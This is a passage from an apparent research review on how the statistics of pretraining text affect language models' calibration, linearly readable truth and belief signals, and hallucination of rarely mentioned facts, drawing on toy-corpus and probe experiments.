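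The team also tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to output the model's answers straight from a GSM8K question. Where the add-on imitated the model's answers closely, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on imitated poorly in the reasoning cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This check needs no answer key. It also suggests that a probe at the end of a question could look for how strongly the model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

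Multiple-choice results agree. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. ECE from token probabilities was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the tuned ones in their usual chat format. But when the base models had to state a percentage for each option, their ECE was 0.17 to 0.52. The loss argument doesn't cover stated confidence, because the training target for a percentage is whatever figure appeared in the document. Long answers are another gap, because the evidence for semantic calibration comes from short answers that need only one step, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out.

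### A corpus that is wrong 70% of the time

The proof concerns a distribution of questions paired with answers, and in pretraining the answers are whatever the documents contain. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus complete the phrase "The capital of Kazakhstan is", 700 of them with Almaty and 300 with Astana. (The numbers are again fictitious.) If a model gives Almaty probability $q$ and Astana the rest, its average loss on the next word is

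$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that assigns 99% probability to the true answer has a loss of 3.23, more than five times as high. So a model that fits the text perfectly has 70% confidence in a false answer, and training penalises it for giving the true answer any more probability.

Whether this model is calibrated depends on what its answers are scored against. In new documents from the same source, Almaty is the next word 70% of the time, so calibration is perfect. If the answers are instead scored against a current atlas, Almaty is always wrong, and ECE on a test of such questions would be 0.70 even though training had worked exactly as intended.

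A corpus with errors can still produce a model that is calibrated to the world. Take all the questions on which 70% of the documents agree. A model that fits the text has 0.70 confidence in each majority answer, so it is calibrated to the world if the majority is right on 70% of those questions. If the majority is right on 95%, the model is underconfident by 25 points. If it is right on 40%, the model is overconfident by 30. In general, the corpus has to satisfy

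$$\Pr(\text{majority answer is true} \mid \text{majority share} = c) = c$$

for every share $c$. Next-word training does nothing to bring this about. It is a property of the text, and developers change it when they filter or repeat documents. The Olmo 3 team repeated their best pages up to seven times. If all 300 Astana documents were such pages and the Almaty documents were not, the corpus would contain 2,100 copies of the true answer against 700 of the false one, and the fitted confidence would move from 70% for Almaty to 75% for Astana.

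Real models follow the counts only roughly. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL gave two planted, conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 after fine-tuning, close to an even split. But *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes how models tend to prefer the correct answer when their training text contradicts itself. Its main corpora contain each problem once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so any consistent preference must come from something other than frequency.

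Confident errors are easy to find, but their source is harder to establish. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers for each question. All three repeated the error in four of the nine errors audited from a DeepSeek model and two of the eight from Claude Sonnet. Counting repeated answers can't flag such errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to name people and things that are more popular than the right answer, which would be expected if models fall back on what their training text mentions most. However, it measured popularity with Wikipedia and Wikidata counts because the training data wasn't available. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces false statements back to pretraining corpora and separates cases where the false fact was in the data from cases where the data held the correct one. Some errors fit both categories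 because a corpus can contain both versions.

### When a test set is close enough to the corpus

Language models are pretrained on large, varied corpora, not on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that the corpus contains enough text like each test set, and that the model can identify which kind of text it is continuing. The loss argument then applies to each kind separately.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents in the Kazakhstan corpus are reference works, and 190 of those name Astana. Then 690 of the other 800 documents name Almaty. A model that fits both kinds of document gives Astana a probability of 95% when the prompt looks like an encyclopaedia, and gives Almaty 86% elsewhere. The five solved examples in the team's prompts probably help in the same way, because they make the text look like a quiz with a reliable answer key.

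School maths and trivia plausibly meet these conditions. TruthfulQA doesn't, because its questions draw on popular misconceptions, so the team expects models to be miscalibrated on it. SimpleQA is harder for the theory to explain. Its questions were chosen because earlier models got them wrong, which could easily have selected for confident mistakes, yet base models stayed calibrated on it.

The study never measures how close a test set is to the training corpus, so a bad result on any dataset could be blamed on its being too unlike the training text. With open corpora, researchers could test this properly by counting how often documents give each answer in contexts like the prompt, then comparing those shares with the model's confidence.

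More training on the same kind of text doesn't reliably correct popular errors. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) shows models obviously true and obviously false claims as examples, then tests them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Over pretraining, models switch back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so their performance doesn't improve steadily.

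### The spread of human guesses

An older study seems to contradict the claim that models match their text. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 passage openings for which about 40 people each had guessed the next word. They sampled next words from three models and measured the total variation distance between the two sets of guesses,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|$$

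which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42, so even a perfect imitation wouldn't reach zero. GPT-2 did worst where many continuations were plausible.

Ilia and Aziz attribute the gap to the training data. Most contexts in a corpus appear only once, so a model is trained on one continuation of each and rarely on the range of words that different people would choose. The newest model in the study is a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so the distances are a poor guide to current models.

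The result is compatible with the loss argument. GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02 when scored against the word that came next, while the human guesses, treated as a model, had an ECE of 0.14. GPT-2 was therefore better calibrated to the text than the readers were. Calibration is an average over many contexts, so a well-calibrated model can still spread its probability wrongly in any one of them. Readers' guesses also differ from what writers write, and pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what writers write.

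A follow-up tested the explanation by changing the data. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, fine-tuned two models on the same kind of passages, with different targets for the next word:

| Average distance from human guesses | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Original next word only | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human guess only | 0.556 | 0.563 |
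| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on ordinary text barely helped, and training on the full range of people's guesses helped most, as the explanation predicts. But training on the most common guess alone produced about 90% of the improvement in GPT-2 and 80% in Mistral. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which word people typically guess, and less from learning how their guesses vary. The experiment also used fine-tuning on about 40 short passages, which is very different from pretraining. Training on all the guesses also made Mistral less accurate on factual questions with only one right answer.

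## Small artificial corpora that produce a readable truth or belief signal

The loss argument covers a model's output but not what its activations contain. To study the activations, researchers have trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial text whose statistics they chose. They therefore know what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and can test whether a linear probe finds it. Unlike studies of finished models, these experiments let researchers both control the training text and read the activations. But the signals they read are beliefs about where a text came from or whether it is true, not doubt about the model's own answer.

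### Two coins

Imagine a corpus in which every document records the tosses of a single coin. Half of the documents use coin A, which lands heads 80% of the time, and half use coin B, which lands heads 20% of the time. No document names its coin. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{HH}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.34} \approx 0.94$$

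The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76. A model that ignores the earlier tosses can do no better than putting 50% on heads, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that puts 76% on heads here has an average loss of 0.55. Training therefore rewards a model for storing something equivalent to the 94%, although that number appears nowhere in the corpus.

The network could store the number of heads minus tails instead of a belief about which coin is being flipped. Both carry the same information, because each head multiplies the odds on coin A by four and each tail divides them by four. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) introduces its own experiment with two coins and leaves open whether networks store such beliefs or compute them from running tallies.

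### Reading a belief from activations

Order matters in most text, unlike in coin tosses. A hidden Markov model is a simple source with this property. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to another state with fixed probabilities. One example endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 and 1/3 to the random digit. If the next token is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1, because a 0 always follows the random digit.

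In general, the observer's belief is a list of probabilities $\eta$, one for each hidden state. After token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where row $i$, column $j$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. For every possible input, they calculated an ideal observer's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state. They then fitted a linear map from the model's 64 final-layer activations to these three probabilities. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the mapped activations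 reproduced it. The fit improved during training until the mean squared error was 0.0004, a typical distance of about 0.02 from the correct belief.

The error was similar when the team fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

A second source emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Here, different beliefs often imply the same next-token probabilities, so a probe that finds the belief must be detecting more than those probabilities. Distances between the mapped activations closely followed distances between ideal beliefs (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) and followed distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). But the team had to combine the activations of all layers, because no single layer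 contained the full belief.

Training led the model to store the belief in a linearly readable form, although the task did not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this source perfectly without storing the belief that way.

Later experiments extend the result to more complex sources. Ray and colleagues mixed two versions of the three-state source, drawing each training sequence entirely from one of them. A linear map recovered the belief about both the source and its current state with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences. The same procedure on an untrained network gave 0.45, so belief probes should be compared with an untrained baseline as well as with chance. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an R² of at least 0.992 for two sources that influence each other. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), models trained on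 several independent sources represented the belief about each source in a separate set of directions, at right angles to the others. Such beliefs are easier to read separately than features that overlap because the network has too few dimensions for them.

### Truth as a hidden state

Some writers are more accurate than others. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this is right, a model can use the truth or falsity of earlier statements to better predict later ones.

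The artificial corpus consists of four-token sequences: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "Kazakhstan, Astana, France, Paris". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are right. Otherwise the generator draws both at random. True and false sequences have the same style, so a model can detect the false ones only by checking whether the first attribute is the one that most often follows its subject, which is all "true" means in this corpus.

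A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair should give the right second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of the second attribute after a right one, and spread its probability evenly after a wrong one. When there are many possible attributes, the check lowers the loss on the second attribute by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

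This is 0.69 when half of the sequences are true, 0.056 when 99% are, and zero when all are.

The simplest model has one attention layer followed by a normalization step that rescales the activation vector to a fixed length. In the trained model, the subject adds a signal for its usual attribute, and the attribute that actually appears subtracts a signal for itself. A similar addition and subtraction happens for the subject. These signals cancel when the pair is correct. Otherwise, they remain and make the activation vector longer, so normalization shrinks every number in it more.

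For example, if all the learned signals have strength 1, the vector's length before normalization is √2 after a right pair and √3 after a wrong one. Normalization then shrinks a number that marks the token's position from 1 to 0.71 after a right pair and to 0.58 after a wrong one. A linear probe can distinguish right pairs from wrong ones using that number alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could distinguish them at this point without normalization. The rescaling also helps prediction by making the model more confident in the second attribute after a right pair.

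The team then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but at that stage it gave the usual second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or a million sequences, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time. A checkpoint from between these two stages would answer almost every true sequence correctly but have no readable truth signal.

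Model capacity also affects whether a corpus produces a readable signal. Ravfogel and colleagues report that with 256 activations per token, the final AUROC was 0.91 for 512 facts and 0.86 for 4,096. With 32 activations, it stayed at chance.

### Weakening the pattern

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of true sequences from 50% to 100%. The signal appeared at every share up to 99.9%, but it appeared later in training as the share rose, which fits the shrinking improvement in loss. At 100%, the fully trained models learned the facts but never developed the signal. Their attention quickly settled on the current token, so the information needed to check the first pair never reached the prediction. In a simpler, less realistic version with fixed attention, a truth signal formed even when all the text was true.

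In every corpus, the two attributes in a sequence were either both right or both random, so the experiments didn't test weaker co-occurrence. The loss argument still implies that the incentive to track truth would fall much faster than the link between the attributes. If half of all pairs are true and the second pair always shares the first one's status, checking whether the first is true lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. If the second pair shares that status in only 75% of sequences, the reduction is 0.13 nats, and at 50% it is zero.

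In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on each of two corpora of equations. Four simulated authors wrote the equations using 8 to 20 invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, two authors are mostly right about every operator and two are mostly wrong. In the other, each author is right about a different set of operators, so reliability on one operator doesn't carry over to the rest. The researchers fitted a probe on half of the operators to predict whether a model's next answer would be true, then tested it on the other half. The probe worked better on the model trained on the corpus where each author's reliability was consistent across operators.

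This is direct evidence that the structure of a corpus affects how readable a signal is. However, the second corpus probably has a smaller share of true equations. If the four sets of operators don't overlap, at most one author is reliable on each operator, and no more than about 30% of the equations are true, compared with 50% in the first corpus. The team scored the probe with F1, which depends on how common each class is, so part of the difference in scores could come from the different shares of true equations.

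Both toy corpora also simplify falsehood. False attributes are random in the corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues, whereas a popular misconception repeats the same error. Models treat random and repeated errors differently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which measures only output probabilities, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the competing errors were random, but 48.8%, or no preference, when they followed one consistent false rule. In the four-token corpus, a myth that outnumbers its correction would even count as "true". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes on full-size models may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

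### From toy text to web text

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with short English sentences about real facts, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. Models with two to nine layers went through the same two phases, and by the end a probe separated true from false almost perfectly. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that one truth signal would cover many subjects.

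Existing language models also respond to whether earlier text is true. When the team put two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama-3-8B assigned the correct ending a probability 4.55 times lower than after true sentences. Shifting the activations along the model's truth direction tended to raise that probability again. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, its share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. Both results are consistent with a model inferring what kind of author wrote the text it is continuing. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, which could explain part of Alpaca's improvement.

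To see whether the two phases occur in ordinary pretraining, Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile. Each input contained four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. At the last statement, they measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct word, how much the entropy of its predictions rose after false context, and how well a linear probe could distinguish true context from false.

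| Training step | Correct word (%) | Rise in entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The phases overlap much more in Pythia than in the toy setting. The probe improves while the model is still memorising, perhaps because pretraining keeps introducing new facts. The final AUROC of 0.831, a probe error of 0.17, is far from perfect separation. The measurements also look noisy, since an untrained model should score about 0.5 and the score drops by 0.05 between two late checkpoints. The team found no sign that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The table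 supports the general idea that a truth signal develops during pretraining, but not the specific mechanism. Because all the checkpoints come from one corpus, it also can't show which property of the text is responsible.

The evidence that real documents have the required structure is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of these events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). The loss argument implies that using one such event to predict another gives a gain of only about 0.0002, compared with 0.10 if the link were perfect. The total gain could be larger in a long article, which has many events. In this kind of annotation, however, "certainly false" marks an event that the article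 presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled flight. An accurate article can contain many of these, so the figures don't measure how often false claims cluster.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known structure to realistic text. A language model wrote about 102 million tokens while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens he switched to a neighbouring one. He then trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. An ideal observer with access to the writing model could identify the active direction for 76.2% of tokens. A probe on the new model identified it for 57.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and recovered the observer's belief with an R² of 0.49.

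A comparison model trained on text written without any pushing had a low R², while one trained on text with the same eight directions but random jumps between them reached 0.41. So most of the signal came from exposure to the eight patterns, and at most 0.08 came from learning their order. With only one model per corpus, that 0.08 could partly be noise between runs. But the random-jump model matched the main model on text before the first switch, where knowing the order can't help, which supports Jerpelea's interpretation. This is the best evidence here that changing a natural-looking corpus can create a readable belief.

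Nobody has yet confirmed such beliefs in a model trained on ordinary web text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together behave like a belief over three or more alternatives. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed the main test, predicting upcoming tokens better than their best single feature. The tentative labels for these five all concern grammar or sentence structure, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

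### Belief about the source and doubt about the answer

Even a perfect belief signal of this kind could be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. After ten heads in a row, the odds favor coin A by about a million to one, but the next toss still has a 20% chance of tails. An overseer who read the belief as confidence in the next token would greatly overestimate how predictable that token is.

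Uncertainty about the source can also make a model uncertain about the answer, but only where the sources disagree. In the invented corpus about Kazakhstan, reference works name Astana 95% of the time and other documents about 14% of the time. If a prompt gives no clue to the kind of document, and the model considers both kinds equally likely, its probability for Astana is about 54%. Both kinds of document would name Paris as the capital of France, so the model would be sure of that answer even if it were just as uncertain about the source.

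The truth signal has a different limitation. In the four-token corpus, every subject has one usual attribute, and the model memorises nearly all of these attributes before the signal appears. The probe detects whether the text the model is reading is false, but it is almost never tested on facts the model doesn't know. To make the model uncertain about a fact, a corpus would need subjects that appear too rarely for the model to learn, or subjects its documents disagree about.

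## Rare facts, single mentions and invented people

A web corpus names the capital of Kazakhstan many thousands of times, but it may give an ordinary person's birthday only once, in an obituary, and most people's birthdays not at all. A model trained on such a corpus should be less certain about birthdays than about capitals. Statisticians have long had a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, and researchers have more recently tested trained networks on biographies of invented people. The studies below count or vary how often facts appear, and several also measure the model's output probabilities, but none fits a probe for the model's internal representation of uncertainty.

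### Estimating what the corpus left out

Suppose that 10,000 statements about birthdays, drawn at random from a much larger collection, include 2,000 about people who appear only once in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is

$$\frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{observations}} = \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.20$$

This is because a statement picked at random from the 10,000 can be treated as the last to arrive. It has a 20% chance of being one of the 2,000 single mentions, in which case none of the other 9,999 statements concerns the same person. The next statement to arrive is in almost the same position, so about 20% of the probability lies on facts that the sample missed.

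The denominator is the number of statements, not people. If the other 8,000 statements cover 400 famous people, each mentioned 20 times, 83% of the people in the sample appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on errors. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, the same share of real text. Next-word training pushes models towards calibration, for the reasons that Nakkiran and colleagues and others give. If 20% of real statements concern facts missing from the corpus, a calibrated model has to spend about 20% of its output on statements it never saw. It can't tell which of these are true, and every birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% is false. With a probability of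 at least 99%, the bound is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of single mentions and $n$ the number of observations. For birthdays this formula guarantees nothing, because the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. It is informative only for facts with vastly more possible falsehoods, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. The third term is then negligible. With 2,000 single mentions among 10,000 observations, the last term is 0.07, so a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 13% of the time. With a billion observations the last term is negligible too.

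The proof assumes that every document contains at most one fact, that the corpus has no errors, and that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing in the corpus makes one unseen statement much more likely than another. The result therefore doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also doesn't apply to facts that usually appear several times, such as references to books and articles. Kalai and Vempala conclude that when chatbots invent references, the cause is probably something else, such as limited model capacity.

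Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their version can cover birthdays, because the term for the number of falsehoods shrinks to 2/364, or 0.005. But it needs far more data, because it also subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$. This term is 0.90 for 10,000 observations, so the bound still guarantees nothing in the example above. For a billion observations the term is 0.005. If 20% of those observations were single mentions, a calibrated model would get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

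These errors need not be about the facts mentioned once. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound can't be much higher by describing a model that remembers every fact in its corpus, including those mentioned once, and errs only on facts it never saw. The number of facts mentioned once indicates how many unseen facts there are.

### Errors that look like guesses

The theorem concerns how often a model is wrong, and in the birthday case it predicts mistakes made with low confidence. A calibrated model with no information about a person would give each date a probability of about 0.3%, for an entropy of 5.9 nats. Ten sampled answers would usually be ten different dates, so anyone who sampled more than once could see that the model was guessing.

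Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between its answers was a sign of uncertainty, even though it never declined to answer.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the whole approach because the probability that a model gives an answer doesn't have to match the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 70%. If it samples its reply, it is right 58% of the time, but if it always gives the more likely answer, it is right 70% of the time. The objection matters for facts that a model partly knows, but it changes little for a birthday the model never saw in training, since even the most likely date is almost certainly wrong. A model can avoid that error by abstaining, as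 Kalai and colleagues agree. Their bound shows only that a model that never errs can't also be calibrated to its corpus.

### Changing the share of single mentions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by changing the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to vary the share of single mentions from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

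That slope is half of what the theorem gives for a calibrated model. The models became less calibrated as single mentions increased, which lowers the bound. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the models trained on the most single mentions must have had a miscalibration of at least about 0.4. Counting single mentions therefore isn't enough to predict a model's error rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four models from the older T5 and GPT-2 families on biographies of invented people, with 15.5% to 99.8% single mentions. Models trained on a smaller share of single mentions again made fewer false statements. They also repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. In the smallest T5 model, with 27.65% single mentions, the repetition cut false statements by roughly 40% but made calibration worse. The model shifted probability towards facts it had learned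 well and away from the uncertain ones, where most of its errors were.

The team's claim that this improvement did not reduce accuracy is true only in comparison with accuracy when the repetition began. Without repetition, the model's answers to direct questions kept getting slightly better. The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current systems, responded differently. Early repetition reduced their false statements by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them.

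Repeating text can reduce a model's errors while making its probabilities a worse guide to what its corpus contains, which is a mixed result for oversight. Miao and Kearns didn't measure whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, which is what an overseer would most want to know. Developers routinely change how often facts appear by removing duplicate pages and repeating good ones, and rewriting a corpus with a language model may drop rare facts altogether.

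### Biographies of people who don't exist

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch rather than fine-tuning ones that had already learned many facts, so every fact came from text they controlled. They invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. For each kind of fact they had 25 sentence templates, such as "[name] is a native of [city]". Each biography combined six filled-in templates in random order.

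The name and the kind of fact always come before the answer, so predicting the answer's tokens tests recall. For each person, the team held out five templates for each kind of fact for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. Because universities were assigned at random, a model that has learned only which 200 are possible should give each one a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of $\ln 200 = 5.3$. Any lower loss shows that it has learned something about individuals.

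The standard model had 44 million parameters and saw about two million biographies, or 32 per person. It learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned which answers were possible. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected of a model that knows nothing about individuals. Finally, it began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was learning to attend to the name. When the team gave a new model the attention patterns of a model that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

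Zucchet and colleagues then varied how often each person appeared:

| Sampling scheme | How often people appear | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All equally often | Long plateau, then fast learning about everyone |
| Power law | The person ranked $i$ appears in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$ | Shortest plateau at $\alpha$ of 0.6 to 0.8, but slow learning about rare people |
| Celebrities | One group appears 2 to 16 times as often as the rest | Similar to the power law |
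| Warm-up | A subset first, then everyone equally | Short plateau and the best recall at the end |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. Some imbalance helps because the attention patterns learned from frequent names also work for rare ones. The benefit was largest when there were many people or training was short. With 128,000 people, a model with a warm-up reached 94.9% accuracy. A model that spent all its training on 83,000 of them would have scored 63.3% on the full population, so having fewer people to learn doesn't fully explain the gain.

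In one experiment, a model was trained on biographies of 128,000 people. Of these, 8,000 were "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the others, with about 89 biographies each compared with 11. The model was confident and correct about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate on everyone else.

As in the invented test on capitals and songs, a probe could score well on such a model just by recognising the celebrities. Its AUROC would be 0.83 if the test had equal numbers of both groups and the model got every celebrity right. Researchers who compare corpora with different frequencies would therefore need to score their probes separately within groups of people who have similar numbers of mentions.

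### Confidence about strangers

The most direct evidence about uncertainty comes from testing the models on another 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The right response to an unfamiliar name is to spread probability evenly over the possible answers, and at first the models did this. But soon after they began to learn about the people in the training data, their loss on the unfamiliar people rose above what an even spread would give, because they had started to favour particular answers without any information about those people.

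The models still gave their top answer a lower average probability for people absent from their training data than for people in it, and their predictions had higher entropy. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that these errors could be detected from the output to some extent. They call the experiment preliminary and compare only averages. Confidence levels for the two groups could still overlap a lot, so the averages don't show how well confidence would identify individual errors.

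The overconfidence may be consistent with the argument that next-word training produces calibration. A corpus that describes each of 64,000 people about 32 times contains practically no single mentions, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of encountering a new person is close to zero. Once training is well under way, every name has already appeared, so the loss never penalises a confident guess about an unfamiliar person. In a web corpus, new names keep appearing, and the model must make predictions about people it has not seen before. If this explanation is right, rare names help train a model to be uncertain, and developers who filter them out would remove some of that training.

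Zucchet and colleagues mention that progressively increasing the size of the population didn't significantly affect these measurements. This is evidence against the explanation, which predicts less overconfidence when new people are added throughout training. But they give no figures, and a proper test would hold the number of biographies fixed and vary the share of people who appear only once. It could also fit a probe to the activations at the end of each name to see whether it separates unfamiliar people from familiar ones better than the output entropy does.

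### How often a fact must appear to become linear

Frequency also affects how a model stores what it does know. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the link between a country and its capital, in models pretrained on ordinary text. It is one of the few studies to connect counts from the pretraining corpus to activations, though it doesn't cover uncertainty.

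The team calls a relation linear if a single formula, $Ws + b$, works for all its examples. Here $s$ is the activation vector for the subject, such as "France", and the result should approximate the final activation from which the model produces "Paris". They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit a subject's activations so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeeded.

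"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. In the OLMo models, this count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score. Scores were consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together, on average, at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Relations that reached their model's threshold early in training also tended to be linear early.

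These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't imply that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn a fact. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. But the causality score for that relation was 44%, so a model can apparently recall rare facts without storing them in the simple form that linear methods detect. Nobody has tested whether models also represent uncertainty about rare facts in a form that linear methods miss. If they do, a linear probe would work worst on rare facts, where a warning would be most useful.

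Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing that would have meant pretraining models on altered corpora, which was too expensive for them. Common relations may also be easier in other ways. Several of the best-known relations concern countries, and these have few possible answers and appear in very regular sentences.

The team also reversed the calculation, using measurements of linearity to estimate how often an object (the answer, such as "Paris") occurred in the corpus. For relations left out of the fitting, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Estimates based on the model's probability for the right answer were much less accurate. The method partly carried over between models. When it was fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42%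 using output probabilities and 31% from always guessing the average.

Such estimates are still too inaccurate for an overseer to use as a warning that a model is answering about something it has rarely read. One estimate for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high. Two estimates for Princess Diana, each based on a different son, were 5,826 and 131, when the true count was 27,094. The method was weakest at estimating how often the subject and the answer appeared together, which is the count that matters for recall. For that count, it barely beat guessing the average.

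### Seen and unseen sentences about causes

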